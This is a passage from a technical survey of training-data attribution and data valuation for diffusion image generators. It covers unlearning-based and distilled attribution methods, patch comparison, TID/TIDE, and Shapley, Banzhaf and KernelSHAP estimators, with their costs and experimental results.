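The influence formula is symmetric: swapping the generated picture and the training image leaves the result unchanged. Attribution by unlearning makes use of this. Instead of removing each training image and measuring the effect on the generated picture, it removes the generated picture's fit from the model and measures the effect on each training image. Wang and colleagues take one step that raises the loss of the generated picture,

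θ′ = θ* + (α/n) · F⁻¹ g_q

where α is a step size and F is an approximation to the Hessian. The score of training image i is the rise in its own loss, L(x_i; θ′) − L(x_i; θ*). To first order this equals (α/n) · g_iᵀ F⁻¹ g_q, the influence function again up to a constant factor. The difference is practical. The program needs only one gradient, that of the generated picture, and can score the training images by running the network forwards.

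The method has to evaluate every training image for each generated picture. On MS-COCO, which has 118,287 captioned photographs, Wang and colleagues evaluated each image at 20 noise levels with each of five captions, which required about 12 million evaluations per generated picture. These took 2.28 hours on an A100 GPU, compared with 21.5 seconds to generate the picture.

In their November 2025 paper, they trained a fast image search to approximate these scores, which are slow to compute. They generated 5,000 pictures, found the 10,000 training images most similar to each, and scored those images by unlearning, which gave 50 million scores. At the speed above, this would take roughly 1,000 GPU-hours. They then trained a small network on top of existing image and text features, so that the similarity between a generated picture's vector and a training image's vector predicts that training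 image's rank. For a new picture, the search computes one vector and finds the training images with the nearest vectors.

To test the rankings, Wang and colleagues deleted the top-ranked images for each of 110 generated pictures, retrained from scratch and measured the rise in the picture's loss, shown here in thousandths:

| Ranking | Time per picture | Storage | Top 500 deleted | Top 4,000 deleted |
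|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | – | 3.51 | 3.47 |
| DINO similarity | 12 ms | 0.35 GB | 4.76 | 8.06 |
| Journey-TRAK | 3.6 min | 290 GB | 4.44 | 5.72 |
| TRAK | 3.8 min | 290 GB | 5.18 | 7.05 |
| D-TRAK | 47 s | 30 GB | 5.44 | 9.59 |
| Unlearning (improved) | 2.28 h | 1.9 GB | 5.83 | 10.70 |
| Distilled search | 19 ms | 0.35 GB | 5.28 | 9.35 |

By this measure, the distilled search keeps most of unlearning's accuracy, and it is about 400,000 times faster. The improved version of unlearning replaces a cruder diagonal approximation, which scored 9.78 in the last column, with a refinement of K-FAC.

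The distilled search does less well when judged by the regenerated pictures. With 4,000 images deleted, the mean squared pixel difference was 0.063 for the distilled search and 0.058 for the same features before training, compared with 0.078 for D-TRAK and 0.075 for unlearning. Training the search on unlearning scores improved its predictions of the loss much more than its predictions of pixel changes.

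Unlearning aims to estimate LOO influence to first order, while the distilled search predicts only how the images rank by influence. Wang and colleagues point out that the search may lose information about the degree of influence, including whether it is concentrated in a few images or spread over many. The search also learns mostly from training images that already resemble the generated picture. An influential image that looks nothing like the picture probably enters the search's training data only as a random example, if at all, and the training procedure gives all random examples the lowest rank.

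Wang and colleagues also applied the method to Stable Diffusion, with candidates from a collection of 400 million LAION images. Retraining was infeasible, so they tested only whether the search reproduced the unlearning scores on 100,000 candidates per picture, and the accuracy of those scores on Stable Diffusion remains untested. The search reproduced the scores well only when it included text features, which suggests that the unlearning scores on this model largely follow caption similarity.

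### Comparing patches without access to the model

*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, from October 2025, compares image patches using only the generated image and the training images. It builds on an exact formula for the noise prediction with the lowest possible loss on a finite training set. This prediction depends on a weighted average of the training images, with more weight on those closer to the noisy input. A model that followed the formula exactly could only reproduce its training images, but a variant that applies it to small patches can combine pieces of different images into new ones.

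The method uses the patch weights as scores. For a noisy patch p from the generated picture and a training patch u, the weight is

w(p, u) = exp(−‖p − √ā_t · u‖² / 2(1 − ā_t)) / (the same expression summed over all training patches)

At each position in the generated picture, the program adds up the 100 largest weights from each training image. It then sums these totals over all positions and averages over five noise levels. It uses larger patches at higher noise and repeats the comparison at half resolution. The result also shows which parts of a training image match which parts of the picture.

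The paper compares the LDS of several methods on generated pictures:

| Method | 5,000 photographs | CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 4.0% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| TRAK | 5.8% | 2.2% | 7.0% |
| Patch comparison | 15.9% | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| D-TRAK | 18.8% | 11.1% | 16.8% |

The patch comparison did much better than TRAK, which has full access to the model. Removing the 1,000 images that the patch comparison ranked highest changed the pixels of the regenerated pictures slightly more than removing D-TRAK's top 1,000 did, but removing D-TRAK's changed the pictures' CLIP similarity slightly more.

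The program requires no training or gradients, but each query involves a lot of arithmetic. For CIFAR-10, it compares each of the picture's 1,024 patches with 1,024 patches in each of 50,000 images, which is about 52 billion comparisons per noise level at full resolution. It performs these comparisons as convolutions, which GPUs handle efficiently.

The method measures similarity and does not target LOO influence. The paper calls the result a principled guess at how the training data might have influenced the picture. If two training images are identical, for example, they have equal weights and both can rank near the top, but the LOO influence of each would be close to zero because the other copy remains when one is removed. Like DAS scores, the weights are never negative.

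### Estimating the change in the network's output

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced TID, which generalises the squared difference in outputs that DAS estimates to other kinds of diffusion model. It estimates this difference with K-FAC factors instead of random projections. TID runs the generated image and the training image through the network with the same noise level and noise pattern, and takes the gradient of the network's summed output for each. It then multiplies the two gradients through the inverse curvature and squares the result. The final score is the average over 32 noise levels.

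Two departures from the derivation improved TID's rankings on CIFAR-10. Using the same noise for both images raised the average AUC from 0.758 to 0.835, because with independent noise the gradients differed partly on account of the noise. Scaling the gradients to equal length raised it from 0.783 to 0.835. TID also omits the leverage and residual corrections that the exact Newton step requires, since they changed the AUC by less than 1%. The score is derived from an explicit LOO target, but because the gradients are scaled, it estimates only the ranking of LOO effects and not their size.

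TID is slow because it has to recompute the gradients of all the training images at all the noise levels for each batch of queries. For CIFAR-10, storing these gradients would take about a petabyte, and recomputing them takes 1.6 million forward and backward passes. Estimating the curvature factors takes the same number of passes and took 1.7 hours on an H100, so scoring a batch probably takes at least as long. The faster version, TIDE, is a small network that takes the diffusion model's internal activations as input and is trained to reproduce TID's rankings. Training and setup took between 3.8 and 10 hours, depending on the dataset. TIDE then attributes an image in milliseconds, and its rank correlation with TID is 0.86 to 0.89 on generated images.

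The average AUCs in the removal test were:

| Ranking | CIFAR-10 | Paintings | Captioned photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| Mirrored unlearning | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

Mirrored unlearning, the method of Serrà and colleagues, fine-tunes the model separately for each generated picture. On CIFAR-10, the differences among the last three rows are too small to rank them, given standard errors of about 0.01 to 0.03 over six runs. TID's lead on paintings is clearer.

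### Following one feature through the denoising steps

A single score per image cannot show whether a training image contributed to the subject of a picture or to its style. *Attributing How, Not Just Which* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) scores the training images separately for each feature. To study the style of a watercolour dog, for example, the method runs the same noisy picture through the network twice, once with the original condition and once with a different style but the same subject. The difference between the internal activations is the network's response to the style. The method records the strength of this response and the direction in which it changes over the denoising steps. It does the same for every training image, then ranks the images by how closely their records match the generated picture's, after adjusting for variation common to the whole training set.

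Zhang and colleagues trained a generator on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then had it generate red triangles. They checked whether the ten top-ranked training images had the right shape or the right colour, depending on which was the target. Averaged over the two targets, the method was right 93% of the time. D-TRAK almost always found the right colour but found the right shape only 1% of the time. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, 51% of the method's top five images belonged to the right group of classes, compared with 45% for D-TRAK, 41% for TRAK and 12% for DAS.

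Once the program has stored a record for every training image, each query takes little computation. It needs only the new image's record and one weighted product per training image, with no gradients.

These tests measure whether the top-ranked images contain the feature, not whether they influenced the picture. On paintings in five styles, the top-ranked image had the right style every time, but a program that recognised styles could do the same without any information about the generator. Zhang and colleagues say their score is distinct from LOO influence. They prove an exact formula for the effect of deleting one image's record from the stored set while the diffusion model stays unchanged.

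They also retrained a painting generator after deleting either the images they ranked highest or a random set of equal size. Deleting the top-ranked images changed the retrained models more, and more consistently, than deleting random ones. This suggests that the top-ranked images matter to the model as a group.

### How much data the tests remove

All of these tests remove more than one image at a time. The LDS results above come from models trained on random halves of the data. Wang and colleagues deleted between 0.4% and 3.4% of the training set for each picture. The removal test for the patch comparison deleted 1,000 images, a fifth of the smallest collection.

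Liu and colleagues deleted the most data. They removed the top 2% of training images for each of 20 pictures, which together made up 21% to 33% of the training set, depending on the method. The random control removed about 33%, because random choices for different pictures overlap less. Rankings that repeatedly chose the same images were at a disadvantage because they removed less data. On paintings, for example, CLIP similarity removed only 21%, which may partly explain its low AUC.

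Such deletions measure joint effects rather than LOO influence. Adding up scores in an LDS test is also a problem for DAS and TID, because their scores are squared. If two training images push the network's output in opposite directions, removing both may change very little, yet the sum of their scores is large.

Zhang and colleagues object to the LDS for a related reason. When a feature is common in the training data, a random half still contains many examples of it, so the model's output barely changes and the test has little to detect. A direct test of these methods as estimates of LOO influence would compare their scores with the effect of removing a single image and retraining, as in Dai and Gifford's experiment with 385 models, and would repeat the retraining over enough seeds to average out the noise.

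## Data Shapley values and how they are sampled

LOO influence is only one of the marginal contributions that the Data Shapley value averages:

Shapley(i) = (1/n) Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain player i. Here |S| is the number of players in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such coalitions of that size. Dividing by this number averages the marginal contributions within each size, and the factor 1/n then averages over the n sizes.

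Random orders give the same value. Let the players join one at a time, with every order equally likely, and record how much the utility changes when player i joins:

Shapley(i) = average over all orders of [v(P with i) − v(P)]

where P is the set of players who joined before i. The formulas agree because |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! of the n! orders put exactly the players in S before i. That is a share of 1 / (n × C(n − 1, |S|)), the weight in the subset formula.

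Suppose two artists, A and B, supply images for fine-tuning a generator. Its aesthetic score is 4.0 before fine-tuning, 5.0 with only A's images, 4.6 with only B's, and 5.2 with both.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| B, then A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In the subset formula, A adds 1.0 to the empty coalition and 0.6 to the coalition of B alone, so A's value is (1.0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. B's value is (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4.

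For the utility of the empty coalition, v(∅), Lin and colleagues use the utility of the model before any training on the contributors' data. This choice cannot change the ranking, because v(∅) enters every contributor's value with the same weight, −1/n.

*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For training data, it measures what a player adds on average when it is uncertain which others will take part. An artist might want to know this before a collection is complete, whereas LOO influence measures what a player adds to a collection that is already settled.

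But the list of possible participants is still fixed. In *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020) point out that the same item can have quite different values in a seller's dataset and a buyer's. They propose averaging the value over datasets drawn from a wider population, and prove that this average equals the expected gain from adding the item to a random sample of random size.

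### From game theory to training data

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation. His 1967 paper includes an example of a market for gloves, in which a left and a right glove together sell for $1 and unpaired gloves are worthless. If one trader has a left glove and two traders each have a right glove, the values are about $0.67 for the left glove and $0.17 for each right glove. Under pure competition, the price of right gloves would fall to zero because there are too many of them. The Shapley value still gives their owners something, since either could have completed the pair. Similarly, two artists with interchangeable styles would each receive some value, even though either could replace the other.

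Two groups applied the idea to training data in 2019. Jia, Dao and colleagues (*Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*) were building a market with a large US hospital, in which patients would contribute medical records and analysts would pay to train models on them. They needed a rule for dividing the payments among the patients. Ghorbani and Zou (*What is your data worth?*) introduced the name Data Shapley and stressed that a data point's value depends on the rest of the training data, the learning algorithm and the measure of performance.

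Ghorbani and Zou worked with classifiers. In one experiment they mislabelled some training examples, then inspected the data from the lowest score upwards to see how soon they found the errors. Ranking by Data Shapley exposed them fastest on all three datasets. LOO influence did reasonably well with logistic regression but was close to random inspection with the other two models. Ghorbani and Zou also scored groups of patients, treating 22 British health centres as the players. One centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Its patients with and without the disease did not differ significantly in age, which was the strongest predictor in the overall population.

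### The four axioms

The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only score that satisfies four conditions at once:

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the total gain from training on everyone's data. In the example with two artists, the values add up to 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, which is the rise from 4.0 to 5.2. The LOO scores are 0.6 and 0.2, so they leave 0.4 unassigned.
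- **Symmetry.** If two players add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they have equal scores. Two exact copies of a photograph therefore have the same score, whatever their position in the dataset.
- **Null player.** A player who adds nothing to any coalition has a score of zero.
- **Linearity.** If the utility is a weighted sum of several utilities, each player's score is the same weighted sum of the separate scores. A developer who has scored an artist's effect on the loss of each of 100 generated pictures can average those scores to get the effect on the average loss.

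Linearity is less useful for many global properties of image generators. FID and diversity depend on the whole set of generated images, so adding up an artist's scores for individual images does not give the artist's score for either property.

The null-player condition gives a score of zero to any player that never changes the utility. It rarely applies to images, because even a redundant picture usually adds something to an empty or very small coalition. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) objects that the condition assumes contributions are additive, which is often false in machine learning. The condition does not require additivity, since it covers only players that never change the utility. A player with a score of zero is not necessarily null, because it may help some coalitions and harm others by the same amount.

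The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists only three axioms from Shapley's original work, because his efficiency axiom also covers null players. It requires that if only the members of some coalition T affect the utility, their scores add up to v(T). If a player with no effect is added to T, the total stays the same, so that player's score must be zero.

Ghorbani and Zou also list three conditions, but theirs are symmetry, the null player and additivity, without efficiency. They state that these determine the Shapley value up to a constant factor and that LOO influence does not satisfy them. This is a mistake, because LOO influence satisfies all three, and the axioms favour Shapley over LOO only if they include efficiency.

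### Sampling random orders

An exact calculation requires training a model for every coalition, or 2ⁿ training runs. The experiment by Lin and colleagues would need 1,048,576 runs for its 20 labellers and about 5 × 10⁷⁷ for its 258 artists. Researchers therefore estimate the values from a sample.

Permutation sampling follows the random-order formula directly:

1. Shuffle the players into a random order.
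2. Starting from the empty coalition, add one player at a time, train a model after each addition and measure its utility.
3. Record each change in utility as one sample for the player who has just joined.
4. Repeat with m random orders and average each player's samples.

The estimates are unbiased, and each order provides a sample for every player. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation*, give a bound on the number of orders that is sufficient for one player's score:

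m ≥ r² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With this many orders, the estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Here r is the player's largest possible marginal contribution minus the smallest. For r = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 3.689 / 0.0002, or about 18,450 random orders.

Even a utility between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's accuracy, allows marginal contributions from −1 to 1, so r is 2 and the bound rises to about 73,800 orders. Wu and colleagues use r = 1 for accuracy, which is safe only if a given player's data never raises accuracy in some orders and lowers it in others. With 20 labellers, 73,800 orders would take about 1.4 million training runs, more than the exact calculation.

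An error of 0.01 may also be too large, because if 258 artists together raise the utility by 1, their average score is only about 0.004. Reducing ε to 0.001 multiplies the number of orders by 100, to about 1.8 million for r = 1. The guarantee covers only one player. Jia and colleagues give a bound for the whole list of scores, measuring the error as the square root of the sum of the squared errors. With the utility between 0 and 1, ε = 0.01 and the same δ, 258 artists would require about 48 million orders.

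These bounds allow for the worst case, in which marginal contributions vary across their whole possible range. If a player's contributions had a standard deviation of 0.05, about 96 orders would give a 95% margin of error of 0.01. But when Wu and colleagues estimated the values of clothing images for a simple classifier 50 times, using 1,000 orders each time, they found that the estimates varied too much compared with the values themselves. They reduced this variation by sampling each coalition size separately and taking more samples from the sizes at which marginal contributions vary most.

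Truncated Monte Carlo, the method of Ghorbani and Zou, shortens each order. It first measures v(N), the utility of the full model, and sets a tolerance based on how much the measured performance varies when the test examples are resampled. As players join, the program stops training once the utility is within this tolerance of v(N) and records a contribution of zero for each remaining player. If the utility gets that close after 60 of 258 artists have joined, the program skips the other 198.

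Ghorbani and Zou report that truncation saves substantial computation without much bias for classifiers, whose accuracy usually levels off as the data grows. It could fail when the utility is a generator's diversity or the unwanted correlation between sex and melanoma in the skin images. Such a utility may come close to its final value early and then move away again, and the program would then record zeros for players that have a real effect.

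Gradient Shapley, another of Ghorbani and Zou's methods, replaces the separate training runs with a single pass through the data in each random order. It updates the model on one item at a time and treats the change in performance after each update as that item's marginal contribution. This takes much less computation, but it measures contributions to a model that has seen each item only once.

### KernelSHAP

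In permutation sampling, each trained model helps score at most two players, the one who has just joined and the one who joins next. KernelSHAP instead uses every model to estimate every player's score. Lundberg and Lee (2017) developed it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* to measure how much each input feature contributes to a prediction. Lin and colleagues adapted it to score the contributors of training data.

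The method approximates the utility of each coalition by v(∅) plus the sum of its members' scores, β_i. It chooses the scores that minimise the weighted squared error

Σ w(S) × [v(∅) + Σ β_i over the players i in S − v(S)]²

subject to the condition that all the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅). The weights are

w(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

for every coalition except the empty one and the full one, which the condition already takes care of. With these weights and all coalitions included, the best-fitting scores are exactly the Shapley values. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for explaining predictions, traces this result to work by Charnes and colleagues in 1988.

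The two-artist example is a small check. The only other coalitions are A alone and B alone, which have equal weights and gains of 1.0 and 0.6 over the original generator. These gains add up to 1.6, but the scores must add up to 1.2, so the least-squares solution subtracts half of the 0.4 excess from each gain. This gives 0.8 and 0.4 again.

For larger groups, the program fits a sample of coalitions:

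1. Measure v(∅) and v(N).
2. Draw a coalition size s with probability proportional to 1 / [s × (n − s)], then draw a random coalition of that size. With 20 players, sizes 1 and 19 are each about five times as likely as size 10.
3. Train a model on that coalition's data and measure its utility. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for M coalitions.
4. Find the scores with the lowest squared error that add up to v(N) − v(∅). The sampling has already taken account of the weights, so each sampled coalition counts equally here.

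Step 4 has an exact algebraic solution and takes almost no time compared with training.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, could not prove that this estimate is unbiased, so they built an unbiased version. On predictions of people's income, the original had virtually no bias and much less variance than the new version, and they recommend using the original. They also propose training on each sampled coalition together with its complement, which contains everything left out of the coalition. This reduced the variance for the same number of evaluations. A more recent variant, LeverageSHAP, changes the sampling so that every coalition size from 1 to n − 1 is equally likely, according to *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026).

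### Weighting the coalition sizes

LOO influence and the Shapley value belong to a family of scores called semivalues, which satisfy symmetry, the null-player condition and linearity but not necessarily efficiency. A semivalue is a weighted average, over coalition sizes, of a player's mean marginal contribution to all coalitions of each size. Semivalues differ only in the weights.

The Banzhaf value is another member. It gives every coalition the same weight, instead of every size. With five players, the weight on each coalition size is:

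| Other players in the coalition | Number of coalitions | LOO | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 6.25% |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 20% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 20% | 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 100% | 20% | 6.25% |

The Banzhaf value is the average amount a player adds to a coalition when every other player joins independently with probability one half. Most coalitions contain about half of the players, so the value depends mainly on coalitions of that size. With 258 artists, about 95% of its weight is on coalitions of 113 to 144 others. An LDS that uses random halves of the data also tests coalitions of about this size.

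In *Beta Shapley*, Kwon and Zou (2021) argue for giving more weight to small coalitions. They mislabelled 10% of the examples in several 200-example classification datasets. Correct and mislabelled examples had clearly different marginal contributions to small coalitions, but the difference disappeared in large ones, with the two groups overlapping in every dataset above a coalition size of about 150. Their method has two parameters that shift the weight towards small or large coalitions. The Shapley value is a special case of this method, and LOO influence is a limit.

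### The case for Banzhaf under training noise

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, argue for the Banzhaf value because it is less affected by random variation between training runs. They scored CIFAR-10 images by their effect on a neural classifier's accuracy, five times with different seeds. The average rank correlation between repetitions was 0.001 for LOO influence, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value.

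To explain the difference, Wang and Jia define a safety margin for two players whose average marginal contributions differ by at least τ, in the same direction, at every coalition size. The margin is the smallest disturbance to the utilities that could reverse the players' order, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all coalitions. For 20 players, their formulas give τ for LOO influence, about 13τ for Shapley and 512τ for Banzhaf. LOO influence depends on so few models that changing two utilities is enough to reverse the order. The Shapley value gives each very small or very large coalition a lot of weight, because there are few of them, so errors in their utilities affect it most. Banzhaf has the largest margin of any semivalue because it weights all coalitions equally.

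The Banzhaf value is also simple to estimate. One trains models on M random coalitions, including each player with probability one half. A player's score is the average utility of the coalitions with that player minus the average utility of those without. The number of models needed to bound every player's error grows only logarithmically with the number of players.

Sharing the models reduces the effect of training noise. Suppose the aesthetic score varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, and there are 1,000 runs to score 258 artists. Training noise would give each Banzhaf estimate a standard deviation of about 0.03. LOO influence would have only about four runs per artist, so the noise in each artist's average would be about 0.25. The Banzhaf estimates would also have sampling error, because each average depends on which other artists are in the sampled coalitions.

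Wang and Jia prove that no other semivalue can be estimated as a simple difference between two such averages. This advantage over Shapley is limited, because KernelSHAP also uses every model to estimate every player's value. When Wang and Jia compared how quickly the rankings settled, they included permutation sampling and another Shapley estimator but not KernelSHAP.

The safety margin is a worst-case guarantee, as Wang and Jia acknowledge, and real training noise may not affect the coalitions where it would do the most harm. When they used the scores to find mislabelled examples in 13 datasets, Banzhaf did better than Shapley on eight, worse on four and equally well on one. On one of those four, a fraud-detection dataset, Shapley had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.65, against 0.47 for Banzhaf.

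*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) gives a separate argument for Banzhaf. In tests on classifiers, Banzhaf rankings changed the least on nearly every dataset when the researchers switched performance measures. If this also holds for image generators, that stability would help anyone unsure whether to measure quality by FID or Inception Score.

### Whether the scores need to add up

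Using the Banzhaf value means giving up efficiency. In the glove market with one left glove and two right gloves, the Banzhaf values are $0.75, $0.25 and $0.25, which add up to $1.25 although there is only $1 to divide.

Kwon and Zou consider efficiency inessential in machine learning. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant changes their total but not their order, and the order is enough to find the worst training data. The utility is also rarely an amount of money, so there is often no reason for its total to matter. Wang and Jia take the same view.

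Lin and colleagues accept this when the aim is to remove harmful data, but they defend efficiency, the requirement that the scores add up to the model's total gain, when a developer is dividing credit or money. Each score can then serve directly as a share of the reward.

Rescaling the Banzhaf values to add up to $1 gives $0.60, $0.20 and $0.20 in the glove market, but it breaks linearity because the scaling factor depends on the utility. An artist's payment for two products could then depend on whether the developer calculated it for each product separately or for both together. Kwon and Zou prove that two semivalues with the same total for every utility must be identical, so only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency along with the other three axioms.

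Efficiency does not fully settle how to pay contributors, because some Shapley values can be negative and a contributor is unlikely to agree to pay for having supplied unhelpful data. Ghorbani and Zou do not propose paying people exactly according to their Shapley values. The axioms also do not guarantee that the score is useful for other purposes. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) notes that a score can satisfy them without being good for choosing training data.

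A correct total is also no evidence that the individual estimates are accurate. KernelSHAP constrains its estimates to add up to the total, v(N) − v(∅). In permutation sampling, the changes along each order always add up to this total, so even a single random order gives the correct total.

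## The cost of Shapley values for image generators

A sampled estimate of Shapley values has two costs, and they multiply. The estimator needs the utilities of M coalitions, and each utility requires training a model and generating enough images to measure it:

total time = M × (training time + generation time)

Lin and colleagues timed both parts in their experiments with labellers, celebrities and artists. The table gives minutes per coalition, as training time plus generation time:

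| Method | 20 labellers | 50 celebrities | 258 artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 77.4 + 20.8 | 213.4 + 26.5 | 190.6 + 6.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 6.1 + 18.9 | 17.5 + 27.0 | 4.4 + 6.4 |
| Pruning and fine-tuning | 4.4 + 14.0 | 11.0 + 11.9 | 4.5 + 6.1 |

Generation time depends partly on how many images the utility requires. The Inception Score for the labellers took 10,240 images per coalition, the diversity score for the celebrities took 1,024, and the aesthetic score for the artists took only 50.

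Lin and colleagues used 500 coalitions for the labellers and the celebrities and 1,000 for the artists. Retraining a model for each coalition on eight GPUs would take 4.3 days for the labellers, 10.4 for the celebrities and 17.1 for the artists. Using fewer coalitions makes the scores less accurate. For the labellers, Shapley values from 500 retrained models had an LDS of 71%, compared with 49% from 100 models.

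These generators are small. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a diffusion model took hundreds of GPU-days and generating 50,000 images took about five. At that rate, generating 50,000 images for each of 500 coalitions would take about 2,500 GPU-days, not counting training.

### Sparsified fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues reduce the time per coalition by starting from the finished model instead of random parameters. They call their method sparsified fine-tuning:

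1. Prune the trained model by removing the weights with the smallest absolute values. This reduced the labellers' model from 35.7 to 19.8 million parameters and the celebrities' model from 274 to 70.9 million. For the artists, it reduced the trainable part of the model from 5.1 to 2.6 million.
2. Fine-tune the pruned model on everyone's data to restore its performance.
3. For each coalition, take a copy of the pruned model and train it briefly on that coalition's data: 1,000 steps for the labellers, 500 for the celebrities and 200 for the artists. Training from scratch took 20,000 steps in the first two cases.
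4. Generate images with each copy, measure the utility, and fit KernelSHAP to the results.

A coalition then takes an average of 18.3 minutes for the labellers (5.3 times faster than retraining), 22.9 for the celebrities (10.4 times) and 10.5 for the artists (18.6 times). Most of the saving comes from the shorter training. Pruning adds little for the artists because Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with LoRA in that case, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Pruning these matrices does not shrink Stable Diffusion itself.

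Pruning also seems to help the model forget the excluded contributors. For 100 coalitions of labellers, Lin and colleagues computed the FID between images from a retrained model and those from each lower-compute substitute. The average was 25.5 for sparsified fine-tuning and 43.1 for fine-tuning without pruning. Without pruning, gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the excluded data, scored 145.2, and influence unlearning scored 67.7. Both did worse with pruning because image quality fell.

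Lin and colleagues prove an error bound for a simplified case. They assume that the training loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and the learning rate is small enough. They also assume that the utility of the best pruned model for a coalition is, on average, within B of the utility of the best full-size model. Under these assumptions, the expected error in the coalition's utility is at most B as the number of fine-tuning steps goes to infinity.

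The bound carries over to the Shapley values. Each value is a weighted sum of utilities, and the absolute weights add up to 2. If C bounds the expected value of the largest error over all coalitions, the expected error of the whole list of scores is at most

2 × √n × C

measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors. A single artist's expected error is at most 2C. With C = 0.01 and a total gain of 1 to divide among 258 artists, that would be about five times the average score. In practice the errors may partly cancel, and an error that is the same for every coalition cancels completely.

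The bound guarantees little about real generators. Diffusion networks do not have convex losses, and 200 to 1,000 steps may be too few to erase what the model learned from the excluded contributors. The proof also assumes how much harm pruning does, and the bound covers exact Shapley values, not estimates with sampling error.

Even in the convex case, the argument requires a unique minimum, which convexity alone does not ensure. A linear model with more parameters than training examples can fit everyone's data exactly. If it does, it also fits each coalition's data exactly, so the gradient is zero, fine-tuning never changes the model, and all coalitions would appear to have the same utility.

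The experiments give some support to the method outside the convex case. Lin and colleagues compared fine-tuning with retraining on 100 coalitions and found that the utilities generally correlated better with more steps. The Shapley values also tended to agree better, but the running time rises in proportion to the number of steps.

### Prompting the full model

Lu and colleagues avoid training a model for each coalition. Their method, SurrogateSHAP, treats a text-to-image model as a collection of generators, one for each label or prompt. A model trained on coalition S would produce images with the distribution

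p_S(x) = Σ π_S(y) · p_S(x | y) over the labels y of the players in S

where π_S(y) is the share of the coalition's training images that have label y. SurrogateSHAP replaces p_S(x | y), which requires a model trained on S, with p_N(x | y), which comes from the model trained on everyone's data. The program draws labels from the coalition in proportion to their frequency, prompts the full model with them and measures the utility of the resulting images. The result is the proxy utility, v̂(S).

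Suppose artist A supplied 30 paintings and artist B supplied 10. For the coalition of A and B, three quarters of the prompts would be "a Post-Impressionist painting by A" and one quarter would be the same prompt with B's name. No prompt would include another artist's name, although the model has trained on other artists' work.

The second half of the method replaces KernelSHAP with boosted decision trees. Each tree checks, one at a time, whether particular players are in the coalition, then outputs a number. The program fits the trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by those before it, and sums their outputs to predict v̂(S).

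TreeSHAP, an existing algorithm, then calculates the exact Shapley values of this prediction function. It is fast because each endpoint of a tree involves only a few players. If an endpoint adds 0.2 to the utility whenever A is present and B is absent, it contributes 0.1 to A's value and −0.1 to B's. By linearity, each player's Shapley value for the whole function is the sum of these contributions.

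Trees can represent interactions between players, while KernelSHAP fits a sum of separate scores and treats interactions as error. Lu and colleagues compared the two on artificial games with ten players and interactions among up to three of them. With 512 sampled coalitions, the relative error was 0.010 for the trees and 0.085 for KernelSHAP. In a game with no interactions, KernelSHAP was nearly exact and much more accurate than the trees.

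Ten players form only 1,024 coalitions, so 512 samples cover a large share of them. For 258 artists, Lu and colleagues used 700 coalitions, a tiny fraction of those possible. They also tested how well the trees predicted v̂ for coalitions left out of the fitting. For the artists' aesthetic score, the trees had a mean squared error of 0.085, compared with 0.236 for a linear model. The trees' advantage was smaller for a set of clothing brands. On one of the two utilities, their error was 0.0011, compared with 0.0014 for the linear model.

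The Shapley values from the trees add up to the predicted utility of the full coalition minus that of the empty one. The proxy cannot measure the empty coalition's utility because that coalition has no labels to use as prompts, so the trees extrapolate it. The total may therefore differ from the real gain from training, which matters if the scores are used to divide a payment.

### How accurate the proxy is

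Lu and colleagues justify the proxy with a stability assumption about the images that the full model and a model trained only on coalition S generate from the same prompt and starting noise. They assume that, for every coalition and prompt, the root-mean-square distance between the paired images is at most ε, measured between vectors of the image features relevant to the utility.

If the utility changes by at most L for each unit of distance, then

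|v(S) − v̂(S)| ≤ L × ε

Both sets of images have the same mix of labels, so they differ only in the distance between each image and its partner. If the images shift by at most ε, the utility changes by at most Lε. No single L holds everywhere for FID, but Lu and colleagues argue that small shifts in the features still change FID only slightly.

The bound is useful only if ε is small, and finding ε requires training models on coalitions, which the method is meant to avoid. Lu and colleagues trained models on 100 coalitions in each of three experiments. The first used CIFAR-20, which has 10,000 photographs in 20 classes. The second used 5,000 Post-Impressionist paintings from the ArtBench collection, and the third used 4,468 product photographs from 100 clothing brands.

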